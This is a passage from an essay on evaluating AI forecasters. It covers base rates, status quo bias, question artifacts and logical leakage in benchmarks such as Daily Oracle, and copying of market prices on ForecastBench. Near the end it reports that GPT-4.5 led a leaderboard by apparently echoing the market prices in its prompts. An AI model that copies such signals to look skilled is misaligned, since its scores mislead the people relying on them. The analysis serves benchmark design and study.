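One of Murphy's examples shows how to adjust well from a base rate. His AI agent searches the web in steps, updating a written summary of the evidence and a probability as it goes. It was asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. In one of five runs, the agent first found that attempts to rename places usually fail, and lowered its probability to 5%. It then found that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had followed, and raised its probability to 65%. Several searches later, it found that WorldAtlas used fixed images instead of live Google maps, and it finished at 28%. The five runs averaged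 57%.

The name did not appear in time. The 28% forecast got a Brier score of 0.078, and the 5% base rate would have got 0.0025, so the agent would have done better on this question by stopping at the base rate. I would still rather trust the process that produced 28%, because the presidential order made the old base rate a poor guide, but one outcome isn't enough to tell which approach is better.

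Surveys of people who build forecasting bots offer weaker support. After its autumn 2025 bot tournament, Metaculus received survey responses from 39 developers, including 29 prize winners. Of the 15 most successful winners, 40% said they calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. The groups were small, so this is a difference of roughly six developers to one. In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus found no relationship between explicit base rates and scores (a correlation of 0.02 among 41 bots). None of the 33 features in that survey had a statistically significant link to performance once Metaculus corrected for testing so many. The autumn result may have been chance, or newer models may work out base rates without special instructions, so that asking for them no longer gives a bot an advantage.

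### What the quiet periods hide

The main objection to the status quo forecast is that its good score comes from the cases where nothing happens. Under the constant-hazard model, a leader whom the army will overthrow tomorrow gets the same probability as one who is safe. A coup in the last month before the deadline comes when the forecast is at its lowest, 2%. Such forecasts are of very little use to an aid agency deciding where to send food next spring, however good their average score.

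In a competition organised by ViEWS, a project that forecasts political violence, entrants predicted how the number of deaths in fighting involving a state would change in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. One of the scores, TADDA, combined the size of the error with an extra penalty for getting the direction wrong, since mistaking an escalation for a de-escalation is a serious error. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that a model predicting zero change everywhere beat every submitted model on this score.

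They trace much of this to the score, which often rewards forecasters for predicting less change than they expect. Absolute error can do the same, as a simplified example shows. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no change, a 30% chance of a rise of 1 and a 10% chance of a fall of 1, so the average expected change is +0.2. A forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 0.40, and a forecast of +0.2 has 0.48, so the forecaster does better by leaving out the expected increase. Squared error reverses the order, with 0.40 for zero and 0.36 for +0.2. A no-change forecast can therefore win because it is hard to improve on, or because reporting a real risk worsens the score. ViEWS asked for probability distributions in a later competition, which lets an entrant forecast calm as the most likely outcome and still give a probability of war.

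### How far base rates go on templated questions

Murphy's experiments suggest how much of an AI system's score a list of base rates can match. For each templated question, he predicted the historical share of "yes" answers for its type, without using a language model. The list got a Brier score of 0.174. His full agent, with web search, statistical tools and a correction for calibration, got 0.139. The list achieved about two-thirds of the agent's improvement over always predicting 50%.

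The comparison slightly favors the list, because he calculated the shares from all of ForecastBench's resolved questions, including those in the test. Even so, some serious competitors did little or no better. Cassi scored 0.163. Foresight-32B, a model trained specifically to forecast, scored 0.180, slightly worse than the list, but that model answered only half of the questions.

Telling the full agent the base rates made almost no difference to its score, which fits the idea that a capable system can work them out for itself, at least for questions like these. For example, a new vaccine for a neglected disease is clearly unlikely within three months, even without looking up the history of vaccine development. All the systems did well on the vaccine and swimming questions, and all did about as well as a coin flip on share prices. The agent's advantage had to come from questions between these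 extremes, such as those about weather stations, where there was a pattern to find and the base rate didn't make the answer obvious.

When Murphy compared 12 versions of his system on 400 questions, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions accounted for less than 3%. A high average on a set with many questions where little changes is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle the others.

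### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent AI forecasts are a hard case because careful people with excellent records relied on what had usually been true and were badly wrong. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity and related developments. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

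A 2.3% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. One such miss is weak evidence of poor judgment, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But when the institute scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, it found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress generally.

A plausible explanation for the two groups' low forecasts is that they held the wrong thing fixed. No AI had ever won a gold medal at the Olympiad, and a forecaster who expects that to continue will give a low probability to a win. If she instead assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace, she has to predict that an AI will eventually win, and only the timing is uncertain. A general bias toward the status quo is a less plausible explanation, because the same groups overestimated improvements in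 climate technology and did much better overall than educated members of the public.

Forecasting a date by extending a trend still requires several decisions, including which measure of progress to use. Metaculus reports two straight-line projections of when AI systems will forecast as well as the best humans. The projection from ForecastBench gives November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028, and the one from Metaculus' own tournaments gives about June 2027. The two projects use different questions, and Metaculus lets its bots read current news, while ForecastBench's baseline models don't have access to it.

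Readers could draw too strong a lesson from this episode, because people who always expect AI to advance quickly have looked wise in recent years, whether or not they had good reasons. Company leaders, for instance, have an interest in promising rapid progress and would probably have made much the same forecasts if progress had slowed.

### Do language models lean toward the status quo?

Several studies have tested language models for biases in one direction, but most of them measure something other than a preference for continuity.

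Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models without web access. On average, all three overestimated the chance of "yes", Claude Sonnet by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14. A lean toward "yes" is a lean toward change on most questions, but toward no change on a question such as whether a president will stay in office, and these averages mix the two. The lean also explains little of the models' errors. Subtracting GPT-4o's average bias from every forecast would lower its Brier score by the square of that bias, 0.014, from 0.183 to about 0.169, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084.

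An earlier study found the opposite bias. Pratt and colleagues (2024) concluded, according to Murphy, that Google's PaLM 2 had looked accurate because it was biased toward "no" on questions that mostly resolved "no".

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure in 60 made-up situations, such as somebody taking an exam. They measured optimism as the amount by which the two answers added up to more than 100%. By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, by 4 to 17 points. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

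The "optimistic" label is doubtful because a model that gives success 60% and failure 50% scores +10, but so does one that gives success 50% and failure 60%, which would be odd to call optimistic. The total measures whether a model overestimates the probability of whatever outcome the question names, which is closer to Spiro's lean toward "yes". Cho and Koshiyama break the score into a success part and a failure part, which can distinguish the two models, but they rank models by the total.

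When the situation included a base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it and the bias vanished. But the stated rate was the answer, which real questions rarely include. The direction of the bias also depended on how developers had trained a model to follow instructions. That training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models that Cho and Koshiyama compared and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. A claim about language models in general may therefore hold for only some of them.

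Studies that directly test whether language models favor the status quo have had conflicting results. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites one in which models on average preferred change and another in which they preferred the current state. Jhang notes that such experiments often fail to separate the effects of calling an option the status quo, selecting it in advance, and hinting that somebody recommends it. These experiments also concern choices more than forecasts. A model might recommend keeping one's current job and still overestimate the chance that people quit theirs.

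A cleaner test would ask each question both ways, with one copy of a model asked whether the president will stay and another whether he will have gone. A lean toward "yes" raises both answers, so it shows up in their sum. A lean toward continuity raises the first answer and lowers the second, so the sum doesn't change. Because the paired answers alone can't reveal that lean, a researcher has to average the first answer with 100% minus the second, then compare the result over many questions with how often presidents actually stayed.

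### Scoring the turning points separately

If status quo forecasts are a problem because quiet periods hide the turning points, the natural remedy is to score the two separately. In the earlier example, 114 of 1,000 leaders leave office within six months. Three forecasters might predict these departures differently. The first uses the constant hazard and gives every leader an 11.4% chance of leaving. The second follows the countries closely and gives 50% to 150 shaky leaders, of whom 75 leave, and 4.6% to the other 850, of whom 39 leave. The third is an alarmist who gives every leader 90%.

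| Forecaster | Brier score where the leader left | Brier score where the leader stayed | Overall (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.785 | 0.013 | 0.101 |
| Close follower | 0.476 | 0.023 | 0.075 |
| Alarmist | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.719 |

The overall scores of the first two differ by only 0.026, but the first column shows that the close follower anticipated the departures far better. Her scores on the leaders who stayed were slightly worse because half of her warnings were false alarms.

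But the alarmist, who knows nothing about any of these countries, has by far the best score in the first column. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only when it covers all the cases. Among leaders who left, the outcome is always 1, so the best forecast is always 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call this the *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the public looks only at forecasts of disasters that happened, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster. Scoring only the second column is just as bad, because the winner would be somebody who always says 0%.

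Reporting both columns together avoids the worst of this problem. Peirce's measure from the tornado debate does this in one number by subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a warning, the close follower warned of 66% of the departures and raised a false alarm for 8.5% of the leaders who stayed, which gives 0.57. The alarmist scores 100% minus 100%, or zero. The constant-hazard forecaster never issues a warning, so she also scores zero.

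Another solution is to group the cases by something known when the forecasts were made, such as whether a country had seen a coup attempt in the past year. Within such a group, forecasters can still expect their best score by reporting what they believe. If an outside panel had listed the same 150 shaky leaders in advance, the close follower would score 0.25 on them and the constant-hazard forecaster about 0.40. The alarmist would score 0.41, because half of those leaders stayed. On the other 850, the first two forecasters would score 0.044 and 0.048, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from the cases where there was a reason to look more closely.

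Either method needs many turning points, and most tournaments have few. With 100 questions like these, only about 11 leaders would leave. Turning points also tend to cluster. In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed the status quo on many Metaculus questions at once, and a forecaster who had taken it seriously in February could get credit on all of them for one good judgment.

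## What can a forecaster learn from how a question was written or chosen?

Base rates and no-change forecasts depend on how the world usually behaves. A question's phrasing, answer options, or inclusion in the set can also contain clues to its answer. A question artifact is a feature of a question's wording or selection that gives away the answer without evidence about the event. A person who answers a few dozen questions will probably miss most artifacts, but a program trained on thousands can learn them without anyone intending it to.

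### A precedent from language tests

Language researchers found this problem in tests of natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers built SNLI, a popular set of about 550,000 pairs, by reading photo captions and writing one sentence of each type for each one.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained and tested a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor dataset, it got about 53%.

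The workers had written the sentences for each answer in similar ways. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for them. Across the set, words like "nobody" and "no" became signs of a contradiction. So did "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have contributed. Their example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and both words were among the strongest signs that a sentence followed from its caption.

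Three leading systems did much worse on the pairs that the classifier got wrong. The best system fell from 86.5% on the full SNLI test to 72.7% on those pairs.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Models that saw only half of each input did better on six of the datasets than always giving the most common answer. The gains were largest where people had written sentences to fit a required answer. Poliak and colleagues also pointed out that such a model might do well because it has learned something about the world, which is more defensible than exploiting statistical quirks. Researchers still use these models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one to help train another model to rely less on artifacts.

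### Wording that gives the answer away

Forecasting questions can have the same problem when their writer starts from the answer. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that a language model writes from news articles. For each article, the model writes two yes/no questions, the first with the answer "yes" and the second with the answer "no". It also writes two questions with short answers, such as a name or place, and makes up three wrong options for each. The version in the paper has 16,783 yes/no and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, from 2020 to 2024.

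Asking a model for one "yes" question and one "no" question makes it hard to score well by always answering "no". But the model must then write a "no" question from an article about something that happened. One published example asks whether the key witness in a New York trial will be "someone other than" Michael Cohen, where most people would ask whether it will be Cohen. If the model often creates "no" questions this way, "someone other than" becomes a clue to the answer, like the crowd workers' "not".

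A question can also reveal an event by assuming it will happen. Another Daily Oracle question asks where the second known human case of bird flu in the United States will be reported by March 2024. Even a forecaster who has no idea where learns that there will be a second case. If another question in the set asks whether there will be one, she can answer it without knowing anything about bird flu.

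The instructions for Daily Oracle are meant to prevent this. They rule out asking whether North Korea will "continue" to send rubbish balloons over the border, because people in the past wouldn't have known that it had started. Yet one of the recommended questions is whether children's sketches of violent scenes will be discovered at Pompeii by May 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that before the discovery. A model that imitates this example is likely to write more questions like it, much as SNLI's workers seem to have copied the example about animals outdoors.

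In a second step, a language model scores each question on seven principles, including whether it leaks information and whether the answer is too obvious. A question needs at least 13 of 14 points to stay in. This can remove obvious giveaways, but as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, artifacts show up only across a whole dataset. For example, the phrase "someone other than" is a problem only when most questions containing it have the same answer.

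### Answer options and templates

Multiple-choice questions give a forecaster more text to search for clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answers on well-known benchmarks from the options alone. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, it got 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. MMLU-Pro is a harder version for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, bringing the number to ten. The model got 41% on it, compared with 10% for guessing, so its lead over guessing was 31 percentage points, up from 14 on MMLU.

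These are mostly tests of knowledge, but a language model also wrote the wrong options in Daily Oracle. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these options may be less likely than the true answer. They suggest this as one reason the models they tested did much better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, while most were close to guessing on yes/no questions. One question asks how much Apple's share price will have risen in the year to the end of June 2024, and one of its options is 149.5%. A forecaster with some knowledge of large companies can rule that out with very little foresight.

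A question's template can reveal the answer even when the question itself is reasonable. In a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 come from ACLED, a database of conflict events, and follow one of two templates. In the first, the forecaster predicts whether a country will have more events of some type, such as riots, over 30 days than its 30-day average for roughly the previous year. In the second, the forecaster predicts whether the number of events will be more than ten times the sum of that average and one.

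Anyone can guess that the answer to the second question is nearly always "no". The first question looks balanced, but its answer is probably also "no" more often than "yes", because violence tends to come in bursts. Suppose a country has ten quiet months with 2 riots each and two bad months with 20 each. The monthly average is 5, and only two of the twelve months exceed it. A forecaster who says 17% every time will look well informed about that country, even if all she knows is that a few violent months pull the average above the rest.

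### Questions written from yesterday's news

Another Daily Oracle question asks whether, in early November 2024, a body will be found inside a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street in Detroit. The answer is "yes", though a sensible forecaster would give this a probability very close to zero, because on almost all city blocks nobody finds a body in a trash can in any given fortnight.

A second forecaster knows that a program wrote the benchmark's questions from news articles. She reasons that an article mentioning this block, a trash can and a body most likely exists because somebody found a body there. So she answers "yes", although she knows no more about Detroit than the first forecaster.

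Suppose a set contains 1,000 such oddly precise questions and 900 of them resolve "yes". A sensible forecaster who gives each one about a 0% chance gets a Brier score of about 0.90, which is nearly the worst possible. A forecaster who knows how the questions were written forecasts 90% on every question and gets 0.09.

Paleka and colleagues quote other questions that resolved "yes", including one on whether a recall of apple juice will grow to include several brands and a total of 133,500 cases. They estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this a subjective judgment. They also say that forecasts from the base rates of similar events do extremely badly on the set. That is strange for a forecasting test, because starting from base rates is among the best-supported advice in the field.

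This is because news mostly reports what happened. A newspaper will report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark.

People who write questions on forecasting sites don't yet know the outcome, and their questions tend to resolve "no". *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used 500 questions from four platforms, all on subjects where news could plausibly affect the answer, and only 15% resolved "yes". On these questions, a forecaster who had learned to say 90% to anything that sounds like a news story would get a Brier score of about 0.69, compared with 0.13 for always saying 15% (lower is better).

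Starting from news isn't the problem in itself. Bosse and colleagues' AI agents also started from news articles, but they wrote questions about what would happen next, and most of those resolved "no". To check for repetition, the researchers had a model compare pairs of questions on the same topic. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and 2% as quite similar. This suggests the questions were varied, but questions about entirely different events can still share a phrase that gives away the answer.

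The fact that a question was asked can also be real evidence. If a tournament asks whether a minister will resign by Friday, somebody has probably heard that she is in trouble. The question's writer knew this before the outcome, so a forecaster who takes it into account is using information available at the time. The Detroit question is different because its writer already knew the answer. Still, the question about the minister would not be evidence if the organiser asked about every cabinet member, so a forecaster who relies on it is partly relying on how the organiser picks questions.

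### The companies that drop out

Questions written afterwards can also leave out whole groups of cases. Investors know this as survivorship bias. A study that covers only investment funds still operating today will overstate how well funds did, because many of the worst have closed.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked for its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been $0. But journalists write less about a company after it shuts down, so a program that generates questions from late-2025 news is unlikely to produce that one.

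A backtest built from later news rewards optimism when it leaves out companies that have closed. Suppose 10 of 100 struggling companies will close by the summer, and the question for each is whether it will report any revenue for the third quarter. In a live evaluation covering all 100, a forecaster who always says 100% gets a Brier score of 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.09 she would get by always saying 90%. In a backtest built from autumn news, the ten closed companies are missing, so she gets a perfect score. Someone who had studied the accounts and correctly identified the weakest ten would get no credit for it in the backtest.

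### When the answer has to be known already

A question can give away its answer if the person building a backtest selects it because it has resolved, even if it was written years in advance by someone with no idea of the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks you to predict whether people will find alien life before 2040 and will grade your answer on the spot. The right answer is "yes", because if nobody had found any by 2035, the visitor couldn't yet know the outcome.

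In their other example, the answer has to be "no" rather than "yes". In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 finds that the question has resolved and includes it. The queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the answer could not yet have been "yes". A forecaster who knows the year of the test can therefore answer "no" without knowing anything about the queen's health.

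When a resolved question has a deadline later than the test, something must have settled it early. If the question is whether an event will happen by the deadline, the event has happened, and if it is whether something will last until then, that thing has ended. The Cavendish banana question from the first section runs to the end of 2034, so if it appeared today in a set of questions resolved "yes" or "no", the answer would have to be "yes".

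Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in two earlier datasets. A 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early and so required no forecasting. The share was at least 10% in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark by Tao and colleagues whose questions had all resolved by August 2024.

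These small shares can matter a good deal, because early resolutions are often surprises. Suppose 10% of a set consists of events that happened early and that an honest forecaster had given a 20% chance. Her Brier score on each is 0.64, while a forecaster who looks at the deadline says 100% and scores 0. Averaged over the whole set, the difference is 0.064, which is larger than the 0.045 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated.

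If a system trains on resolved questions, and those with distant deadlines nearly always resolved "yes", it can learn to associate a distant year with "yes" without reasoning about time travelers. Frozen collections of old documents, which keep later news out of a backtest, don't remove this clue, because it is in the question itself. The clue disappears in a live evaluation, since no question has resolved yet and a deadline in 2036 doesn't indicate whether the event will come early.

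### A small classifier takes the test

Paleka and colleagues tested how well a forecaster could predict with little besides such clues. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to predict answers from the questions alone, without news articles. The model was too old to have learned about the events in the test.

They balanced the yes/no questions so that always giving the same answer would score 50%, which removed any benefit from leaning toward "no". For multiple-choice questions, the model received four options and had to pick a letter. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. With a random split, it might have learned who won an election from one question and used that to answer another.

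Paleka and colleagues describe the highest result in two ways. In the main text of the 2025 version, they report that weak classifiers get over 80% on Daily Oracle's yes/no questions. In the appendix, they report that the classifier gets up to 80% on "even" the four-choice questions. Both may be true, but the appendix has no separate figure for yes/no questions. The difference matters because 80% is more impressive on four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, than on yes/no questions, where it gets 50%.

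They also rebuilt the Daily Oracle pipeline with a newer model, DeepSeek V3, and better instructions, and tested questions from Metaculus and Manifold. They don't give the question format for those two sites, where most questions are yes/no. The last column below is the classifier's improvement over guessing, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect score.

| Questions | Guessing | Classifier | Distance covered |
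|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options (appendix) | 25% | up to 80% | up to 73% |
| Daily Oracle, yes/no (main text) | 50% | over 80% | over 60% |
| Rebuilt version, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold, assuming yes/no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus, assuming yes/no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

The rebuilt version and Metaculus both have 55%, but the classifier did far better than guessing on the rebuilt version and only slightly better on Metaculus. So newer models and better instructions removed some of the clues from the news-made questions but left many in place.

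### What a high score means

A high score shows that clues exist, but not that other systems use them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work on language tests. On Daily Oracle, for example, Dai and colleagues tested large models without access to news, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62% of the 2024 multiple-choice questions right while GPT-4 got 52%. If the appendix figure is right, a much smaller and older model got up to 80% on questions of this kind, close to the roughly 90% that large models approached when they could read the article containing the answer.

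The comparison is rough, because the classifier and the large models weren't necessarily tested on the same questions. But the obvious explanation for the classifier's lead is that DeBERTa had trained on thousands of Daily Oracle questions, while the large models had no such training. Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern with answer options. Their small model got 41% on MMLU-Pro after training on the options, but only 23% when they simply asked it to choose. Question artifacts are therefore probably a bigger danger for systems trained on a benchmark's own questions than for a general chatbot that hasn't trained on them.

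The classifier may also have learned things that a good forecaster should know. In the language tests, a system that ignores the caption isn't doing the intended task, but a forecasting question includes the subject, the threshold and the deadline, which are legitimate grounds for a forecast. If the classifier learned that parliaments rarely pass bills within a fortnight, it learned a base rate. The balancing removed the overall lean toward "no" but not differences between kinds of question. The 55% on Metaculus could easily come from regularities like this, so I wouldn't take it as evidence that Metaculus's questions contain artifacts.

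That explanation is much less convincing for Daily Oracle. It is hard to see how world knowledge could let a small model from 2021 answer 80% of questions about later news. The lower score on the version that Paleka and colleagues rebuilt also counts against the explanation, because changing the model and the instructions did not make the news less predictable.

One way to separate knowledge from artifacts is to train the classifier on one organiser's questions and test it on another's. Knowledge about parliaments should carry over to the new questions, unlike familiarity with one program's phrasing. Researchers have done this in language tests, using examples from annotators whose writing the model had never seen. Another way is to change a suspected clue and nothing else. *Auditing Failure Attribution* studies AI judges that look for the step where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a cue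 within the agent's record and leaves the error where it was. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible. An organiser could likewise reword a forecasting question without changing the event, and a forecaster who is weighing evidence should give the same probability both times.

### What a low score misses

A low score from a classifier that gets only part of the input does not rule out shortcuts in a dataset. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial example. They copied each SNLI pair three times, gave each copy a different answer, and replaced each caption with the answer itself. A classifier that gets only the workers' sentences can do no better than chance, because each sentence appears equally often with every answer, but a system that gets both parts can read the answer where the caption used to be.

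Checking the caption alone would expose that trick, so they built a subtler version with one code word in each part. The answer depends on the combination of the two words, so neither part alone reveals anything about it.

They then found something similar in the real data. A classifier that received only the workers' sentences got 70.1% right. Adding just the last noun of the caption raised the score to 74.6% and cut the classifier's errors by 15%. For instance, the word "camera" was enough for it to classify "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the caption. In similar training examples, children near cameras were smiling.

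One forecasting question can give away the answer to another. The bird flu question reveals that there will be a second case, which would answer a separate question about whether there will be one. A classifier that looks at each question by itself can't connect the two, but a system that receives the whole set can.

A better classifier might also succeed where DeBERTa failed, so Chandak and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds. Questions chosen to be hard for some classifiers can still be easy for a stronger one. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, used wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers couldn't distinguish from the right ones. As Feng and colleagues recount, a stronger model called BERT then solved the test easily.

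### Near-copies with opposite answers

If oddly precise questions mostly resolve "yes", an organiser can add similar ones that resolve "no". Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They had a language model write questions from news articles and then change key details, such as the people or places, while keeping the theme. Another system with web access looked up the answers and was wrong less than 5% of the time in their tests. The final set had 2,621 questions resolving in July and August 2024.

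The idea resembles contrast sets, which *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed for language research. Researchers make small edits to a test example that change its correct answer but leave any telltale wording in place. A system that relies on that wording will get the edited version wrong. Leading models did much worse on these sets. For many tests, one person could produce 1,000 examples in about a week.

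This is harder in forecasting, because an editor can't decide what happens in the world. She can write a near-copy of the Detroit question about another block, and the answer will almost certainly be "no". But if each "yes" question has one such partner, half of all questions about bodies in trash cans still resolve "yes". A sensible forecaster who says roughly 0% to both questions in a pair averages a Brier score of 0.50, which is worse than the 0.25 for someone who says 50% to both. The near-copy makes the precise wording a weaker clue, but a realistic base rate would require questions about many thousands of other blocks.

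The changed details can also become clues. The original question describes a real event, with details that fit together. A language model's edited version may be slightly less natural, and a classifier trained on enough pairs might learn to recognize it. Paleka and colleagues concede in their later paper on pitfalls that, with this method, the edited question is still one that nobody would have asked in advance.

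Deleting the questions that a classifier gets right can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues explain that if an organiser removes every contradiction containing the word "no", the remaining sentences with "no" will have the other two answers, so the word becomes a clue that the answer is not contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the answers instead, which works for clues the organiser has already found.

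An organiser can remove clues in the answer options by leaving out the options and having a model check whether a free answer matches the correct one. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* does this and also rewrites training questions that reveal their answers. Clues can remain in the question itself after both steps. One of the paper's sample questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the background mentions a scheduled vote. The system can search only for news from at least a month before the resolution date, so it may learn from the question that a change is coming.

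### Admitting only questions that could have gone either way

Paleka and colleagues recommend a cleaner solution to logical leakage, which is to backtest only on questions that the researcher could have resolved by the time of the test, whatever the answer. The Sudan question would be excluded because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. A question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before the end of 2023 could be used in a 2024 test, since either answer would be known by then.

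The rule has to apply to the original deadline, because selecting questions only by when they resolved is how the problem arose. For their consistency study, Paleka and colleagues used only Metaculus and Manifold questions that were due to resolve, and did resolve, between 1 May and 15 August 2024. That left just over 500 questions, of which 242 passed their quality checks.

With 242 questions, luck plays a large part in small differences between forecasters' scores. The rule also favors questions with short deadlines. A backtest can use only events from after a model's training data ends, and Paleka and colleagues note that this period is shrinking as developers train on more recent text and replace their models more often. Results on the remaining questions may be a poor guide to how well a model forecasts several years ahead. The rule also doesn't exclude questions written afterwards.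 The question about whether a body would be found on Omira Street passes because anyone could have checked the answer by the end of November 2024. The banana question was written in advance and in good faith, but it can't pass until its answer can be checked in 2035.

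## How much of a score can come from copying the crowd's forecast?

A forecaster who can look up a market price can submit it as her own forecast and get the same score as the traders who weighed the evidence. She doesn't need a base rate or a clue in the question's wording.

Copying the crowd's forecast usually earns a good score. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared prices with outcomes on 3,175 resolved questions that ForecastBench had taken from forecasting sites. On the day the forecasts were due, the prices had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The score was this good partly because many questions were easy, since about half of the prices were within five points of 0% or 100%.

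A forecast close to the market price scores nearly as well as an exact copy. If the price is the true probability, being off by half a percentage point adds only 0.000025 to the expected Brier score, while ignoring the price and missing by 15 points adds 0.0225. Independent judgment can improve the expected score only when the price is wrong.

A copied price is no evidence of the forecaster's judgment, because a short program could submit it without reading the question. Copying also works only if the organiser picks questions that have a public price. A company that wants to know whether one of its suppliers will go bankrupt can't look up the odds.

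### How GPT-4.5 came to lead

Each ForecastBench round now has 500 questions. Half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Metaculus has no traders, but the organisers treat its combined forecast as a price. They fix the questions ten days before forecasts are due, and entrants on the main "Tournament" leaderboard see the price from the day the questions were fixed. A separate "Baseline" leaderboard is for models tested without prices or tools.

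The benchmark's designers anticipated copying. Under the original rules, Karger and colleagues explain, a model that skipped a market question was given the crowd's current forecast, so nobody could gain an edge by collecting prices from the websites. But another rule made copying more attractive. Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day, so a fresh copy would have scored almost perfectly. The models of 2024 made poor use of the prices anyway, and even with them, the best models were only about as accurate as the public's median forecast.

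By October 2025, copying had distorted the leaderboard. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that GPT-4.5 led all AI models on market questions, although OpenAI had released it in February and several newer models had taken part since. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Of 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

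The correlation and the small distances together are hard to explain unless GPT-4.5 was using the price. The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because a forecaster who halved every price would have a correlation of 1 while disagreeing with the market on every question. Some exact matches would also happen by chance, because two people who think an event is nearly impossible will both say 1%.

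Bastani and colleagues point out that the price in the prompt was usually ten days old, and that a model with web access could have copied the current one instead. On Dominus' 3,175 questions, the newer price scored better than the older one, 0.077 against 0.084.

Copying also hid progress. The best Brier score on market questions improved by 0.015 a year among models that saw market prices and by 0.036 a year among models that didn't. A mediocre model that copies the market price already scores close to the market, so a better model that also copies has little room to score better.

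### What a pure copier would score

Dominus asked what leaderboard score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. The calculation uses ForecastBench's scoring rule and figures from 11 August 2026.

To adjust for the difficulty of market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, using the price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters' median forecast had an average squared error of 0.0830 on 57 resolved questions, and the price had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The benchmark then adds the price's average squared error across all market questions, 0.0769, to get 0.0596, which is 75.6 on the Brier Index.

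Someone who submitted the price from the due date would have a difference of zero and an index of 72.26. But entrants saw the older price, whose error was 0.0076 higher. Copying that price gives an index of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
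| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copy of the price shown | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi (May 2026 version) | 76.6 | 0.055 |

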